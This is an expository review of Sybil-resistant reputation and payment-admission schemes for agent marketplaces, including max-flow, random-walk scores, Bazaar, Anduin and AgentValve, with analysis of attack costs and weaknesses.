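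A charge on each sale makes a fake record cost money, but a large enough fraud can still be profitable. Before placing a $500 order, a careful buyer might want to see that the seller has paid $500 in past charges, so that a thief would gain nothing from one theft. If the charge is 1% of each sale, the seller needs $50,000 of past sales, which excludes most small sellers. A 10% charge would reduce this to $5,000 but would leave many sellers with no profit.

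### Copying the whole market

All these rules give the same score whoever is asking, and they treat all identities alike. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* rule can be Sybil-proof. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of dealings, so that renaming the identities would change nothing. (A rule that gives everybody the same score is a useless exception.)

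The proof is short:

1. Take any market in which the attacker ranks below the best-rated seller.
2. The attacker makes a new key for every member of the market, including the buyers. He then copies every receipt, signing for both sides.
3. There are now two identical networks with no links between them. Swapping each member with its copy would leave the overall pattern unchanged, so a symmetric rule has to give both the same score.
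4. The attacker owns the copy of the best-rated seller, which now ties for first place.

The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of this result. No symmetric rule can protect its ranking in every market, even if the attacker may add only one identity. A registry that strictly limited everyone to two identities would therefore still need an asymmetric rule.

The proof assumes that copying is free. With a 1% charge, copying a market with $1 million of trade would cost $10,000, although an attacker would rarely need to copy all of it.

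The other option is to treat identities differently. A buyer can be certain that its own identity doesn't belong to the attacker, so it can compute scores starting from its own dealings, then the dealings of the parties it has dealt with, and so on. The attacker's copy of the market also contains a copy of the buyer, but the real buyer has never dealt with anyone in that copy and has no reason to start from its double. Because each buyer gets its own set of scores, sellers have no single public score to advertise.

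### Maximum flow

One such rule scores a seller by the *maximum flow* from the buyer to that seller through a network of past dealings. Each customer is linked to each seller they have bought from, and the link's capacity is the value of the good work the customer has received from that seller. The maximum flow is the most that could pass from the buyer to the seller if no link carried more than its capacity and everyone in between passed on exactly what they received.

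Suppose the law firm's agent trusts A up to $5, and A has dealt with the attacker up to $3. The attacker has a thousand identities that praise one another without limit. His score is still $3, because all flow that reaches any of his identities must pass through the $3 link from A. A set of links that separates the buyer from the seller is a *cut*, and the flow cannot exceed the capacity of any cut. The $3 link is a cut, and the mutual praise is all on the attacker's side of it, so the praise doesn't raise his score.

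To raise his score, the attacker has to increase the capacity of the cut. If the firm also trusts B up to $4, and the attacker does $2 of honest work for B, his score rises to $5. If he bribes A to exaggerate, the link from A can have any capacity he likes, but no more than $5 can reach A. Buying from honest sellers doesn't help him, because those links run from him to the sellers.

Post, Shah and Mislove applied this method to online marketplaces in Bazaar, which calculates maximum flow over past successful transactions.

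Loiseau distinguishes two guarantees. Under a *value-sybilproof* rule, an attacker can't raise his score by adding identities. Under a *rank-sybilproof* rule, he can't use them to overtake anyone either. Loiseau's slides list maximum flow as value-sybilproof only, because an attacker can sometimes overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose the firm trusts the attacker up to $3 and an honest rival up to $2, and the attacker has also received $3 of good work from the rival. The rival's score is $5. If the attacker withholds the receipt for that work, the rival's score falls to $2, below the attacker's $3.

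*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as rank-sybilproof too. The reason given, that no fake can score higher than the attacker, supports only the claim about value.

PathRank, a rule that scores a seller by the shortest path from the buyer, gives both guarantees. An attacker can lengthen the shortest path to a rival only if he is on it, and then he is already closer to the buyer and ranks higher. But because only the shortest path counts, a hundred separate paths to a seller count for no more than one. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) cites experiments in which maximum flow and a shortest-path rule were both less informative than random-walk rules when nobody cheated.

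Maximum flow has a worse problem, because the attacker can give all thousand of his identities a score of $3, even though he can't raise any score above that. If buyers risk $3 on each identity, he can steal $3,000 after doing only $3 of honest work. Advogato, an older system that Prost describes, limits the number of bad identities it accepts. Each identity it admits uses up one unit of the flow, so a link with a capacity of three lets in at most three bad identities.

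### When fakes can spend the credit

Researchers faced the same problem in file-sharing networks, where members do work for one another and give priority to those who have contributed most. Seuken and Parkes (2011) point out in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* that a website owner creates fake sites only to promote the real one, whereas a fake file-sharer can itself receive work from other members.

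In Seuken and Parkes's example, an attacker does 10 units of work for an honest member. He then reports that several fake identities have each done 10 units of work for him. The honest member believes him and serves the fakes. When their credit runs out, the attacker invents more. They call an attack *strongly beneficial* if the ratio of work gained to work done can grow without limit, and *weakly beneficial* if the attacker gains but the ratio stays bounded.

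Their theorem was that a strongly beneficial attack exists against any rule with four properties:

- Identities with no dealings don't affect anyone's score.
- Renaming the other members doesn't change how a given observer scores them.
- One report from a known member can raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by making false reports about existing members.

The proof starts with an honest stranger who has worked for the attacker and gains credit when the attacker reports that work. The attacker then makes the same report about a fake identity. The observer cannot tell the two reports apart, so it must give the fake the same credit.

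Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this proof. The proof assumes the attack takes no work, but the attacker's reports counted only because he had already done real work for the observer. Counting that work, the attack in the proof is at best weakly beneficial. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Stannat and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding the condition that a new fake identity never lowers the scores of earlier ones. A thousand fakes then gain a thousand times as much as one, for the same initial work. Maximum flow meets this condition, which is why the attacker's thousand identities could each score $3.

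Seuken and Parkes (2014) had already included the initial work in a later version of their theory, *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*. They show that if one trusted member can vouch for any number of strangers, strongly beneficial attacks are unavoidable. They then weaken the requirement so that a trusted member need only be able to get one stranger served, and describe a rule that resists these attacks. The observer keeps a balance for each direct contact, adding a unit when the contact does a unit of work for it and subtracting one when the observer serves somebody because of that contact's reports. The attacker's balance eventually runs out, and new fake identities then get nothing.

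The attacker can still spend his credit through fakes and then use it again under his own name, because the balance doesn't reduce his own score. Another version of the rule does reduce his score, which removes even this weakly beneficial attack. But an honest member then loses standing by reporting that a stranger worked for it, so it may not report the work. Seuken and Parkes prove that if trust can pass through even one intermediary and nobody can gain by misreporting, some weakly beneficial attack always remains.

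Their model excludes payments tied to the work. If the attacker had to pay for what his fakes consumed, he would have to give them the money first and would gain nothing. x402 therefore largely protects sellers from customers who never pay, but a buyer still needs a score to guard against sellers who take the money and disappear. Credit networks offer a more direct remedy, because a member who vouches for a stranger promises to cover the stranger's debts. An attacker then gains nothing by vouching for his own fakes, but such networks need members who already trust one another.

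Seuken and Parkes (2011) also propose a cruder defence, which recalculates each score with every group of up to K identities left out and keeps the lowest result. This prevents an attacker with K or fewer fakes from making a strongly beneficial attack. But a stranger needs more than K reports to get any credit, and a market of 1,000 identities has about 166 million groups of three to check. The defence might work where a third identity is expensive, but not where an attacker can create a hundred keys for free.

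Stannat and colleagues looked instead for conditions that prevent strongly beneficial attacks of any size. The two main conditions are that the fakes an attacker vouches for directly must share the score a single fake would have received, and that a chain of fakes, each vouching for the next, must have a finite total score. This guarantee is loose, since a finite gain could still be a thousand times what the attacker put in. The first condition also lowers the scores of honest sellers. If A has bought from a hundred good sellers, they must share the credit that one would have received alone.

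### Random walks

Random walks share out credit in this way automatically. A walk moves from one identity to another, following each link with probability proportional to the value of the dealings behind it, and has a fixed chance of stopping before each step. An identity that vouches for a thousand others sends each of them a thousandth of its walks.

Where walks start strongly affects how much fake identities gain. Google's original PageRank algorithm, which ranks web pages, lets walks start anywhere. If the attacker adds a thousand fake identities to a market of a thousand, half of all walks start at a fake. If each fake links only to his service and walks have a 15% chance of stopping at each step, about 43% of all walks go straight from a fake to the service.

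*EigenTrust*, a well-known rule for file-sharing networks, starts from a group of pre-trusted members. It first scales each member's ratings so that they add up to 1, then recalculates all the scores until they stop changing:

new score of j = (1 − a) × (sum over all i of i's score × the share of i's trust that goes to j) + a × pⱼ

Here a is the chance of returning to the pre-trusted group. If the group has ten members, pⱼ is a tenth for each of them and zero for everyone else. All buyers see the same scores, so even a buyer with no history can use them. But somebody has to choose the pre-trusted group, so Stannat and colleagues don't regard EigenTrust as fully distributed.

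*Personalised PageRank* needs no common group because it starts each buyer's walks from the buyer itself. Neither rule is Sybil-proof. Suppose the law firm has dealt only with A, and the attacker did a tenth of the work that A has received. If each walk has a 15% chance of stopping at each step, 7.2% of the firm's walks reach the attacker (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.1). Personalised PageRank scores him by his share of all visits, which is about 1.1% if walks never return to him.

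The attacker can make walks return to him by creating one fake identity and having the two identities vouch only for each other. A walk that leaves him then returns with probability 0.85² = 0.72, so each walk that arrives visits him 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.6 times on average, and his score rises from 1.1% to 3.9%. The same loop works against EigenTrust.

*Personalised hitting time*, which Liu and colleagues introduced, counts only whether a walk reaches an identity before it stops. The attacker's score is 7.2% with or without the loop, since repeat visits don't count. Liu and colleagues proved that the attacker's best strategy is to stop vouching for anyone else, and that fakes then bring him no further benefit. They assume that no honest member has vouched for any of the fakes.

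In simulated markets of 500 agents, each of which had dealt with 50 others, a single fake identity raised a cheating agent by about 70 places on average when agents were ranked by personalised PageRank. Ranking by hitting time was very robust even against 50 fakes.

To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues had honest agents pick the highest-scored partner from a random 5% of the market and counted successful transactions. In markets of 100 agents where each cheat had ten fake identities, hitting time did best once cheats exceeded 4% of agents if each agent had few dealings, or 10% if each had many. With almost no cheats, simpler rules did slightly better, including a plain average where dealings were plentiful. The simulated markets favored rules that follow chains of trust because trustworthy agents were more likely to deal with one another, which may not be true of real agent markets.

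Doubling the number of agents multiplies the work of computing exact hitting times by about sixteen. Estimating them by sampling random walks is much faster for large networks, and Liu and colleagues show that it doesn't make the scores easier to manipulate.

### Sybil-proof and Sybil-tolerant

Hitting time is Sybil-proof for the attacker's own score, but his fakes can have scores too. He can arrange them in a long chain, each vouching only for the next. The first fake then gets 85% of his score, the second gets 85% of that, and so on. A walk that reaches him visits on average 1/0.15 = 6.7 identities before it stops, and in a chain each of them is new. His identities' scores therefore total at most 6.7 times his own.

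A rule with such a limit is *Sybil-tolerant*. An attacker may gain by adding identities, but the gain can't exceed a fixed multiple of the reputation he earned through honest work, even if he adds a million of them. The limits in this table are multiples of his honest score, for a thousand identities arranged in the best way for each column:

| Rule | His best single identity | All his identities together |
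| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum flow | 1 | 1,000 |
| Personalised PageRank, 15% chance of stopping | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Personalised hitting time, 15% | 1 | 6.7 |
| Personalised hitting time, 40% | 1 | 2.5 |

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) designed MeritRank to make existing rules Sybil-tolerant. It replaces absolute ratings with shares, as EigenTrust does, and then applies up to three kinds of decay.

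*Transitivity decay* is the chance that a walk stops at each step. Raising it from 15% to 40% cuts the attacker's total from 6.7 to 2.5 times his honest score, but distant honest sellers lose even more. At most 44% of walks reach a seller five steps away at the lower setting, and at most 8% at the higher one.

In MeritRank, *connectivity decay* multiplies an identity's score by 1 − β if too large a share of the walks from the buyer to that identity pass through the same third party. With β = 0.5, each of the attacker's fakes loses half its score, because all the walks to it pass through the attacker. An honest seller whose only known customer is A also loses half its score. The attacker can avoid the penalty by doing honest work for several unconnected customers under several names, but this takes more work.

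*Epoch decay* gives less weight to older feedback.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these measures on almost three years of activity from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency lending system. The data covered 2,057 participants and 35,853 links between them. They added simulated attacks every week after the first twenty. This was a severe test because the attacker was always one of the ten most reputable participants, and the walks also started from those ten.

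Transitivity decay and connectivity decay both limited the attacker's gain, and they worked best together. Connectivity decay changed the scores less than transitivity decay did. The paper's text gives β = 0 as the setting that eliminates the gain, but under its formula that setting would be β = 1. Random walks tolerated the attacks better than maximum flow did.

Epoch decay, which fades old ratings, made the attacks more profitable because new feedback counted for more and the attacker could create new fake identities every week. This creates a tradeoff for marketplaces, since fading old ratings also limits how long someone can misuse a purchased name. Fading might be safer if only feedback from established customers could replace the old ratings, though Nasrulin and colleagues didn't test that.

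Limiting scores also doesn't necessarily limit theft. Stannat and colleagues note that personalised PageRank scores can never exceed 1, yet an attacker can still obtain unlimited work. How much he can steal depends largely on how buyers use the scores. Suppose a buyer gives a $100 order to any seller with a hitting-time score above 1%. In the earlier example, the attacker and the first twelve fakes in his chain qualify, so he can steal $1,300. If the chance of stopping is 40%, only three of his identities qualify. Buyers would be safer if they limited the amount at risk in proportion to the score, and safer still if they subtracted each order from the credit that supported it.

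### Sellers and buyers without connections

Personal scores are hardest on people with no connection to the buyer. A seller with a thousand satisfied customers gets a score of zero if no chain of dealings links the buyer to any of them. Nasrulin and colleagues, who deployed a file-sharing system using MeritRank and signed certificates to 27,259 users, acknowledge this problem. They suggest that honest members deal with many others to keep the network connected. That is easy when members swap pieces of files, but a small business that needs a translation can't commission forty just to make contacts.

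A new buyer is worse off than a new seller because, from the buyer's point of view, every seller's score is zero. The law firm's agent in the directory, which has dealt with none of the twelve translation services, could use scores calculated from the viewpoint of its owner's bank or trade association. Those scores would be only as good as that body's dealings, and a seller who served it well could gain the trust of all its members at once.

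Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) finds a tension in web page ranking between resisting spam and keeping the ranking undistorted, but its proposed rule, Min-PPR, combines low distortion with high resistance. Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture in the MeritRank paper that no reputation system can simultaneously cover every kind of contribution, do without trusted parties and fully resist Sybil attacks. A market might reasonably use different rules for different sellers, relying on personal scores where a chain of dealings exists and letting strangers start with small orders backed by charges or deposits.

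## How have receipt-based schemes performed in tests?

Two systems published in the autumn of 2026 apply maximum flow to payments between agents. Anduin ranks sellers that a buyer has never used, and AgentValve approves or blocks individual payments. Both draw on Bazaar, an earlier system for human marketplaces.

### Bazaar

One eBay fraudster created 260 accounts, used them to fabricate positive feedback, and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) cites this case and proposes a system to limit such losses. The system links any two accounts that have completed a sale with each other and weights the link by the total value of their successful sales. Before each purchase, it flags the sale if the maximum flow between the buyer and the seller is less than the price.

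A thief could still take fifty orders before the first complaint arrived, so Bazaar puts credit on hold. When a buyer spends £10, the system picks paths that can carry £10 and lowers their links by that amount until the buyer leaves feedback:

- After positive feedback, it restores the links and adds £10 to the direct link between buyer and seller.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, it restores the links and adds nothing.
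- After negative feedback, it makes the reduction permanent.

A group of cheats can therefore steal no more than the value of its past successful trade with honest users, however many accounts it has. But the links have no direction, so buying builds credit just as selling does. A thief could buy £1,000 of goods from honest sellers, resell them for £900, and then use the credit to take up to £1,000 of orders he never fills.

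Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from five categories of eBay's UK site, 8.9 million items in all. They built the network from a random 80% of the feedback and ran the rest through the system. It wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of the sales that had ended in positive feedback, depending on the category. These rates are low, but the test included only users with at least five transactions, because Bazaar would flag every purchase by someone with no links. The random split also put some later sales into the network used to assess earlier ones, which a live system could not do.

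Bazaar would have flagged an estimated £164,792 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total. The estimate comes from adding up each seller's sales and counting the value of the negative ones in excess of the positive ones, not from running the flow check on each sale. Some of the buyers who left negative feedback may also have been disappointed rather than defrauded.

### How Anduin scores a seller

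Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, wanted to rate sellers from existing payment records alone, without asking agents for ratings or deposits. They did the work at Circle, the company that issues USDC. Their data cover 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, which 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent. (An earlier proposal to rank x402 services by the reputation of their payers, by Shi and Joo (2025) in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, left testing to future work.)

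Suppose the law firm's agent has paid a scanning service $4 in the past 90 days and now needs a translator. Anduin finds the scanning service's other customers and looks at which translators they pay. A *route* runs from the buyer to a seller it already pays, then to another customer of that seller, and then to the new seller. Each link can carry up to the amount the customer paid the seller.

Now suppose there are two fellow customers. One has paid $8 to the scanning service and $8 to a particular translator, and the other has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to score the translator:

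- The *flow score* is the ordinary maximum flow. Everything has to pass through the law firm's own $4 link, so the score is 4.
- The *sum score* treats each fellow customer separately and lets each one use the whole $4 link. The larger customer contributes 4 and the smaller one contributes 1, so the score is 5.
- The *amplified score* multiplies the $4 link by the number of fellow customers who have paid both services, which is two, and lets them share the result. The link can then carry 8, and the score is 8.

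The flow score can never exceed what the buyer has spent, which makes it hard to inflate but poor for ranking sellers. In the test, 78% of buyers had several sellers with the same score.

### The limit on what an attacker can gain

Ramji and colleagues prove that, under any of the three scores, an attacker's seller cannot score higher than the amount the attacker's identities have paid to honest sellers. Every route to the attacker's translator passes through one of his fake customers. These customers can pay the translator any amount, because the attacker gets the money back, but a fake customer's link to the scanning service is only as large as the amount it has paid there. To reach a score of 100, the attacker has to spend at least $100 at the sellers that the law firm already uses, however many fake customers he uses.

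The theorem holds even if the attacker creates any number of identities and pays himself, losing only the transaction fees. It assumes that he controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays and that no honest fellow customer has ever paid the attacker's seller.

### Accuracy and attack cost

To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated scores from the 90 days before 21 June and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They considered only sellers with at least two customers. A buyer had 381 candidates on average, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

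To measure attack cost, they added a seller with no customers to the data and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to raise it to a given rank for every buyer in the test. They set the fee at $0.017 per transaction. For comparison, they ran the same tests on three simpler scores:

| What the score counts | Buyers whose next seller it ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
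| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All payments to the seller | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow score | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum score | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified score | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified score is about as accurate as counting shared customers, with a difference of about four buyers, but it makes first place 23 times as expensive for an attacker to take. A place in the top 25 is only eleven times as expensive, which matters if buyers compare several sellers before choosing. Counting all payments seems to protect first place very well only because the leading seller had received millions of them.

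The $8,259 is 20% of what the test buyers spent in 90 days, but the protection is uneven:

| Buyers attacked | Their spending | Cost when counting shared customers | Cost under the amplified score | Amplified cost as a share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The largest | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 | 2.3% |
| The 10 largest | $22,981 | $14 | $4,138 | 18.0% |
| The 79 largest | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 | 14.6% |
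| All 813 | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 | 20.0% |

The largest buyer is the cheapest to capture relative to its spending. An attacker only has to beat the score of the best honest seller that the buyer has not yet used, and that score can be low even if the buyer spends a lot. Capturing the largest buyer would have cost about $290 under all three of Anduin's scores, which suggests that the best honest seller it had not used scored about $290. Extending the attack from the 79 largest buyers to all 813 would have cost another $2,769, or 74% of what the 734 smaller buyers spent.

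Ramji and colleagues' headline accuracy of 23.6% comes from a version that uses the logarithm of each customer's spending, but they did not calculate what it would cost to attack that version. It would probably be much cheaper to attack, because taking logarithms makes $100 split evenly among a hundred fake customers count about fifteen times as much as $100 spent through one.

Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the dollars they paid, raised accuracy to 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting. But a hundred fake customers can each record one day of payment on the same day, so the attacker might not have to wait at all.

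### What the accuracy figure leaves out

The test counts a prediction as correct if the buyer paid the seller, whether or not the seller did good work. If many agents try a popular but useless service, a score that ranks it first would count as correct. Anduin also has no equivalent of negative feedback. A robbed customer's payment counts as an endorsement until it is 90 days old, so a thief's score can rise with each theft.

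Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data qualified for the test. Of the others, 132,990 paid nobody in the next 30 days, and 2,843 did not pay an eligible new seller. The test therefore provides little evidence about buyers who seldom return, and those may be the majority. Ling and colleagues found that 73% of paying addresses on Base were active on only one day. If an agent uses a new address for each task, Anduin has no history from which to score sellers for it.

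Some of the payments may also not be real trade. In their data up to June, Ling and colleagues classified 21.2% of x402 payments on Base as fictitious, because an address paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8% were payments within groups of wallets linked by their funding. Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets in November 2025, before Anduin's data begin. Ramji and colleagues also removed self-payments, but they don't describe removing the linked groups.

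These groups could make the predictions look better than they are. If an operator sends fifty of its wallets to the same new service in one week, the earlier wallets make the later ones' choices easy to predict. Rerunning the test with each group counted as one buyer would show how much this matters.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The assumption that the attacker controls none of the buyer's current sellers is demanding, because he could buy such a seller's key or do one honest job for the buyer under another name. Suppose he owns the scanning service that received the law firm's $4. He can have a thousand fake customers each pay $4 to the scanning service and $4 to his translator, reusing the same money. At $0.017 per payment, he spends $34 in fees. The translator then has a sum score or an amplified score of 4,000, and only its flow score stays at 4.

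The amplified score has another weakness if the attacker's translator already has an honest customer. In the earlier example, suppose the $8 customer is honest and the $1 customer doesn't exist. The translator's amplified score is 4. The attacker creates one fake customer that pays the scanning service and the translator a cent each. This raises the multiplier from one to two and doubles the score to 8. The sum score would have risen by only a cent.

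The theorem and the measured attack costs apply only to sellers with no honest customers, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. A fraudster who has served a few real customers, as many would before turning dishonest, could pay far less than $8,259 to reach first place. For this reason, the sum score seems the safer choice, though it is slightly less accurate.

The theorem also limits each seller's score separately. Once the attacker's fake customers have spent enough at honest sellers to put one of his translators first, they can pay 24 more of his translators in the same way for little more than fees. He could then fill the top 25, so a buyer who compared several translators from that list would see only his.

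### AgentValve

AgentValve, the payment defence by Zhang and colleagues, limits the attacker's identities as a group. As in Bazaar, a purchase ties up credit, but AgentValve's links run in one direction and a blockchain contract keeps the accounts. Each link's capacity is the amount one agent trusts another with.

A payment works as follows:

1. A program outside the blockchain looks for paths from the buyer to the seller that can together carry the price.
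2. The contract checks the paths, pays the seller and reserves the capacity, all in one step. Two payments therefore can't use the same capacity at the same time.
3. If the buyer gives positive feedback, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds the price to the direct link from buyer to seller. Neutral feedback only releases the reservation, and so does a missed deadline. Negative feedback removes the reserved capacity for good.

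A thief has to satisfy honest buyers or pay a fee to get his first capacity. He can't build credit by buying from honest sellers, as he could in Bazaar, because receiving a payment does not make an agent trust the payer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment, honest buyers' possible losses cannot exceed the total capacity of the links from honest agents to the attacker's. With two such links of $10 each, the attacker can steal at most $20, however many identities he has. But the seller receives the money at once and a robbed buyer gets nothing back, so the capacity does not insure buyers.

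The limit caps how much an attacker can steal at one time, but not his total over time. Each satisfied customer adds capacity, so he can alternate between honest work and theft. He can also use the same $20 of capacity for repeated thefts if his victims notice too late. A translator that leaves a clause out of a contract might not receive a complaint for months. By then, the scheme would have treated the missing feedback as neutral and released the capacity. A longer deadline would catch more of these frauds but would tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

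### Buyers who lie

Negative feedback removes capacity from every link on the path, so a malicious buyer can use it to damage the market. AgentValve limits this damage by making the buyer pay honest sellers first and by capping path length.

Suppose a path can have at most six links. The attacker pays $10 to an honest seller and gives positive feedback, which creates a $10 link from him to the seller. He then sends $10 along a six-link path that starts with this link and ends at another of his identities, and reports that the service was bad. This second payment comes back to him, but all six links lose $10. Four of those links were between honest agents, so a $10 purchase has let him destroy $40 of honest capacity.

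Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, an attacker can destroy no more honest capacity than his payments to honest agents multiplied by one less than the maximum path length. They acknowledge that this is not a minimum price for the attack, because the attacker gets a service for his $10, and a refund would return the money without removing the link the payment created. He can also block capacity without destroying it by paying himself, leaving no feedback until the deadline, and starting again.

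### Tests of AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues built a network from Ethereum transfers that owners of ERC-8004 agents made to each other from January to August 2026. It had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They treated every transfer as a purchase that satisfied the buyer, so the network shows more trust between owners than a real one would.

The researchers then marked parts of the network as hostile and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The amount at risk under AgentValve stayed the same. Under two simple policies, which let buyers spend more as a seller's positive feedback grew, the amount at risk rose in proportion to the number of identities and was 10,000 times as high with 10,000 Sybils.

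This confirms that the software matches the theorem, which already guaranteed the outcome. The attackers followed a script and could not look for a trusted agent to bribe or a customer who would be slow to complain. Anduin's attack costs are also calculated for an imagined attacker. Neither test shows how much fraud the system would prevent in a working market.

The tests are more informative about how many honest payments AgentValve would block. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments, each of about $12 or less, between owners with at least one path from buyer to seller. When a payment could use up to eight paths of up to ten links each, half went through. For 44 of the 100, the network lacked the capacity by any route. With a single path of at most two links, only 13 went through.

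Only 1.8% of possible buyer and seller pairs were connected by any path, so if the sample was typical, AgentValve would have allowed a payment of this size for about 1% of all pairs. Bazaar did far better on eBay, where the network was much larger and the test left out people with few transactions. In artificial networks where every agent trusted six others, AgentValve allowed almost all payments once it could use four paths of up to ten links.

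A network with few links is also easy to break. When Zhang and colleagues removed the single most important link, almost 12% of the connected pairs were cut off from each other, and removing five links cut off 30%. A malicious buyer who could aim false complaints at those links could disconnect many pairs without destroying much capacity.

### The cost of each payment

Admitting a payment between two agents with a direct link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, depending on the gas price. The median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data is 1 cent, so admission would cost 4 to 21 times as much as the purchase itself. Positive feedback adds another 1.5 to 7.5 cents. If the payment has to follow a single path of eight links, admission alone costs 11 to 56 cents.

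A cheaper blockchain would help. Admission over a direct link uses about twice as much gas as the average x402 payment that Ling and colleagues sampled on Base. At the average cost in their sample, admission and feedback together would cost about 0.7 cents on Base, still most of the price of a one-cent purchase. Agents could instead buy credit in larger amounts, such as $10 for a thousand requests, and run the check once, but they would then have $10 at risk with the seller instead of one cent.

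Even the Ethereum fee is negligible for a $200 translation, so AgentValve suits large, occasional orders. Anduin adds nothing to the cost of each payment, so it suits the tiny purchases that make up most x402 traffic today. An agent could also use Anduin's scores to decide which seller to try, then use AgentValve to limit its possible losses.

### Newcomers

All three systems need help from outside the network to deal with new buyers and sellers, who have no connections yet. This is the *cold-start problem*.

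In Bazaar, a newcomer's friends can vouch for him, and they lose some of their own credit if he cheats. A newcomer without friends can place money in escrow, and the marketplace gives him links worth the same amount. He gets the money back when he gives up the links, unless he has used them for fraud.

Anduin can rank sellers for a new buyer after a single purchase, but it can't help with that purchase. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting from a curated list. Circle runs one, *Agent Marketplace*, which checks sellers' payout wallets against sanctions and tests whether their services are running, but neither check measures the quality of their work. A new seller on Anduin has no score for a buyer until someone who has bought from one of the same sellers as that buyer tries it, so if all buyers followed the rankings, nobody would be the first to try it.

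AgentValve relies on agents called *TrustRoots*, which it assumes to be honest. Whoever sets up the market chooses them and gives them capacity to extend to others. A new seller can pay a TrustRoot a non-refundable fee of, say, $10 and receive $10 of capacity, as long as the TrustRoot has not used up its budget. A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot without paying a fee. If the buyer is satisfied, it gets its own direct link to the seller.

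The fee has to equal the capacity, because otherwise a thief could register repeatedly and steal more than it paid. An honest seller that earns 5 cents on the dollar needs $200 of sales to recover a $10 fee. It can reuse the capacity after each satisfied customer, so $10 is enough to begin with small jobs, but a seller whose smallest job costs $200 has to pay $200 before its first sale.

### What could an attacker earn?

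The attacks in these tests cost much more than the quarter of a cent that, according to Xiong and colleagues, raises a typical agent's ERC-8004 rating on Base. The higher cost deters attackers only if it exceeds what they expect to gain, which depends on how much business a top rank brings in. Neither Ramji and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured this.

Under Anduin's amplified score, an attacker who captured all 813 buyers would have to divert more than 20% of their spending over 90 days to recover his $8,259. If he captured only the largest buyer, he would break even by diverting 2.3% of its spending, or about two days' worth. Most of a buyer's spending probably goes to sellers it already knows, so a new seller competes for only part of it. Of the buyers who paid anyone in the 30 days after the scores were calculated, fewer than a quarter tried an eligible new seller.

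How closely agents follow a ranking also depends on the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page had large effects on which products AI shopping agents chose, and that these effects differed between models. A seller could therefore gain much more from first place when buyers run on one model than when they run on another.

There is currently little money to divert. Ling and colleagues found that, among sellers in Coinbase's x402 catalogue that had received any payment on Base, the median had earned $3.96 in total and only 97 of 624 had earned $100 or more. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million of x402 payments and removed about half as self-payments, bulk transfers or sales by sellers with few buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value looked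 like spending by agents rather than ordinary scripts. Hodge puts agents' spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, so capturing first place for all of Anduin's test buyers would cost about as much as agents spend in a month.

The attack may cost well below $8,259. Ramji and colleagues count the full price of the attacker's purchases from honest sellers as lost, but he receives real services for that money. If he can use or resell half of what he buys, the attack costs him about half as much. A company that already buys from the right sellers could route its normal purchases through fake customers and get the higher rank for little more than fees.

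AgentValve and Bazaar limit how much a thief can take, but theft can still be profitable. A thief who pays a TrustRoot $1,000 for $1,000 of capacity can at best break even on a single theft. If he sells $1,000 of good translations at a 5% profit margin, he earns $50 and gains up to $1,000 of capacity. Stealing $1,000 would then bring him twenty times what he earned from the honest work. Whether he steals depends on how much he expects to earn by keeping his customers, as it did for the agents in the earlier examples who could discard their identities.
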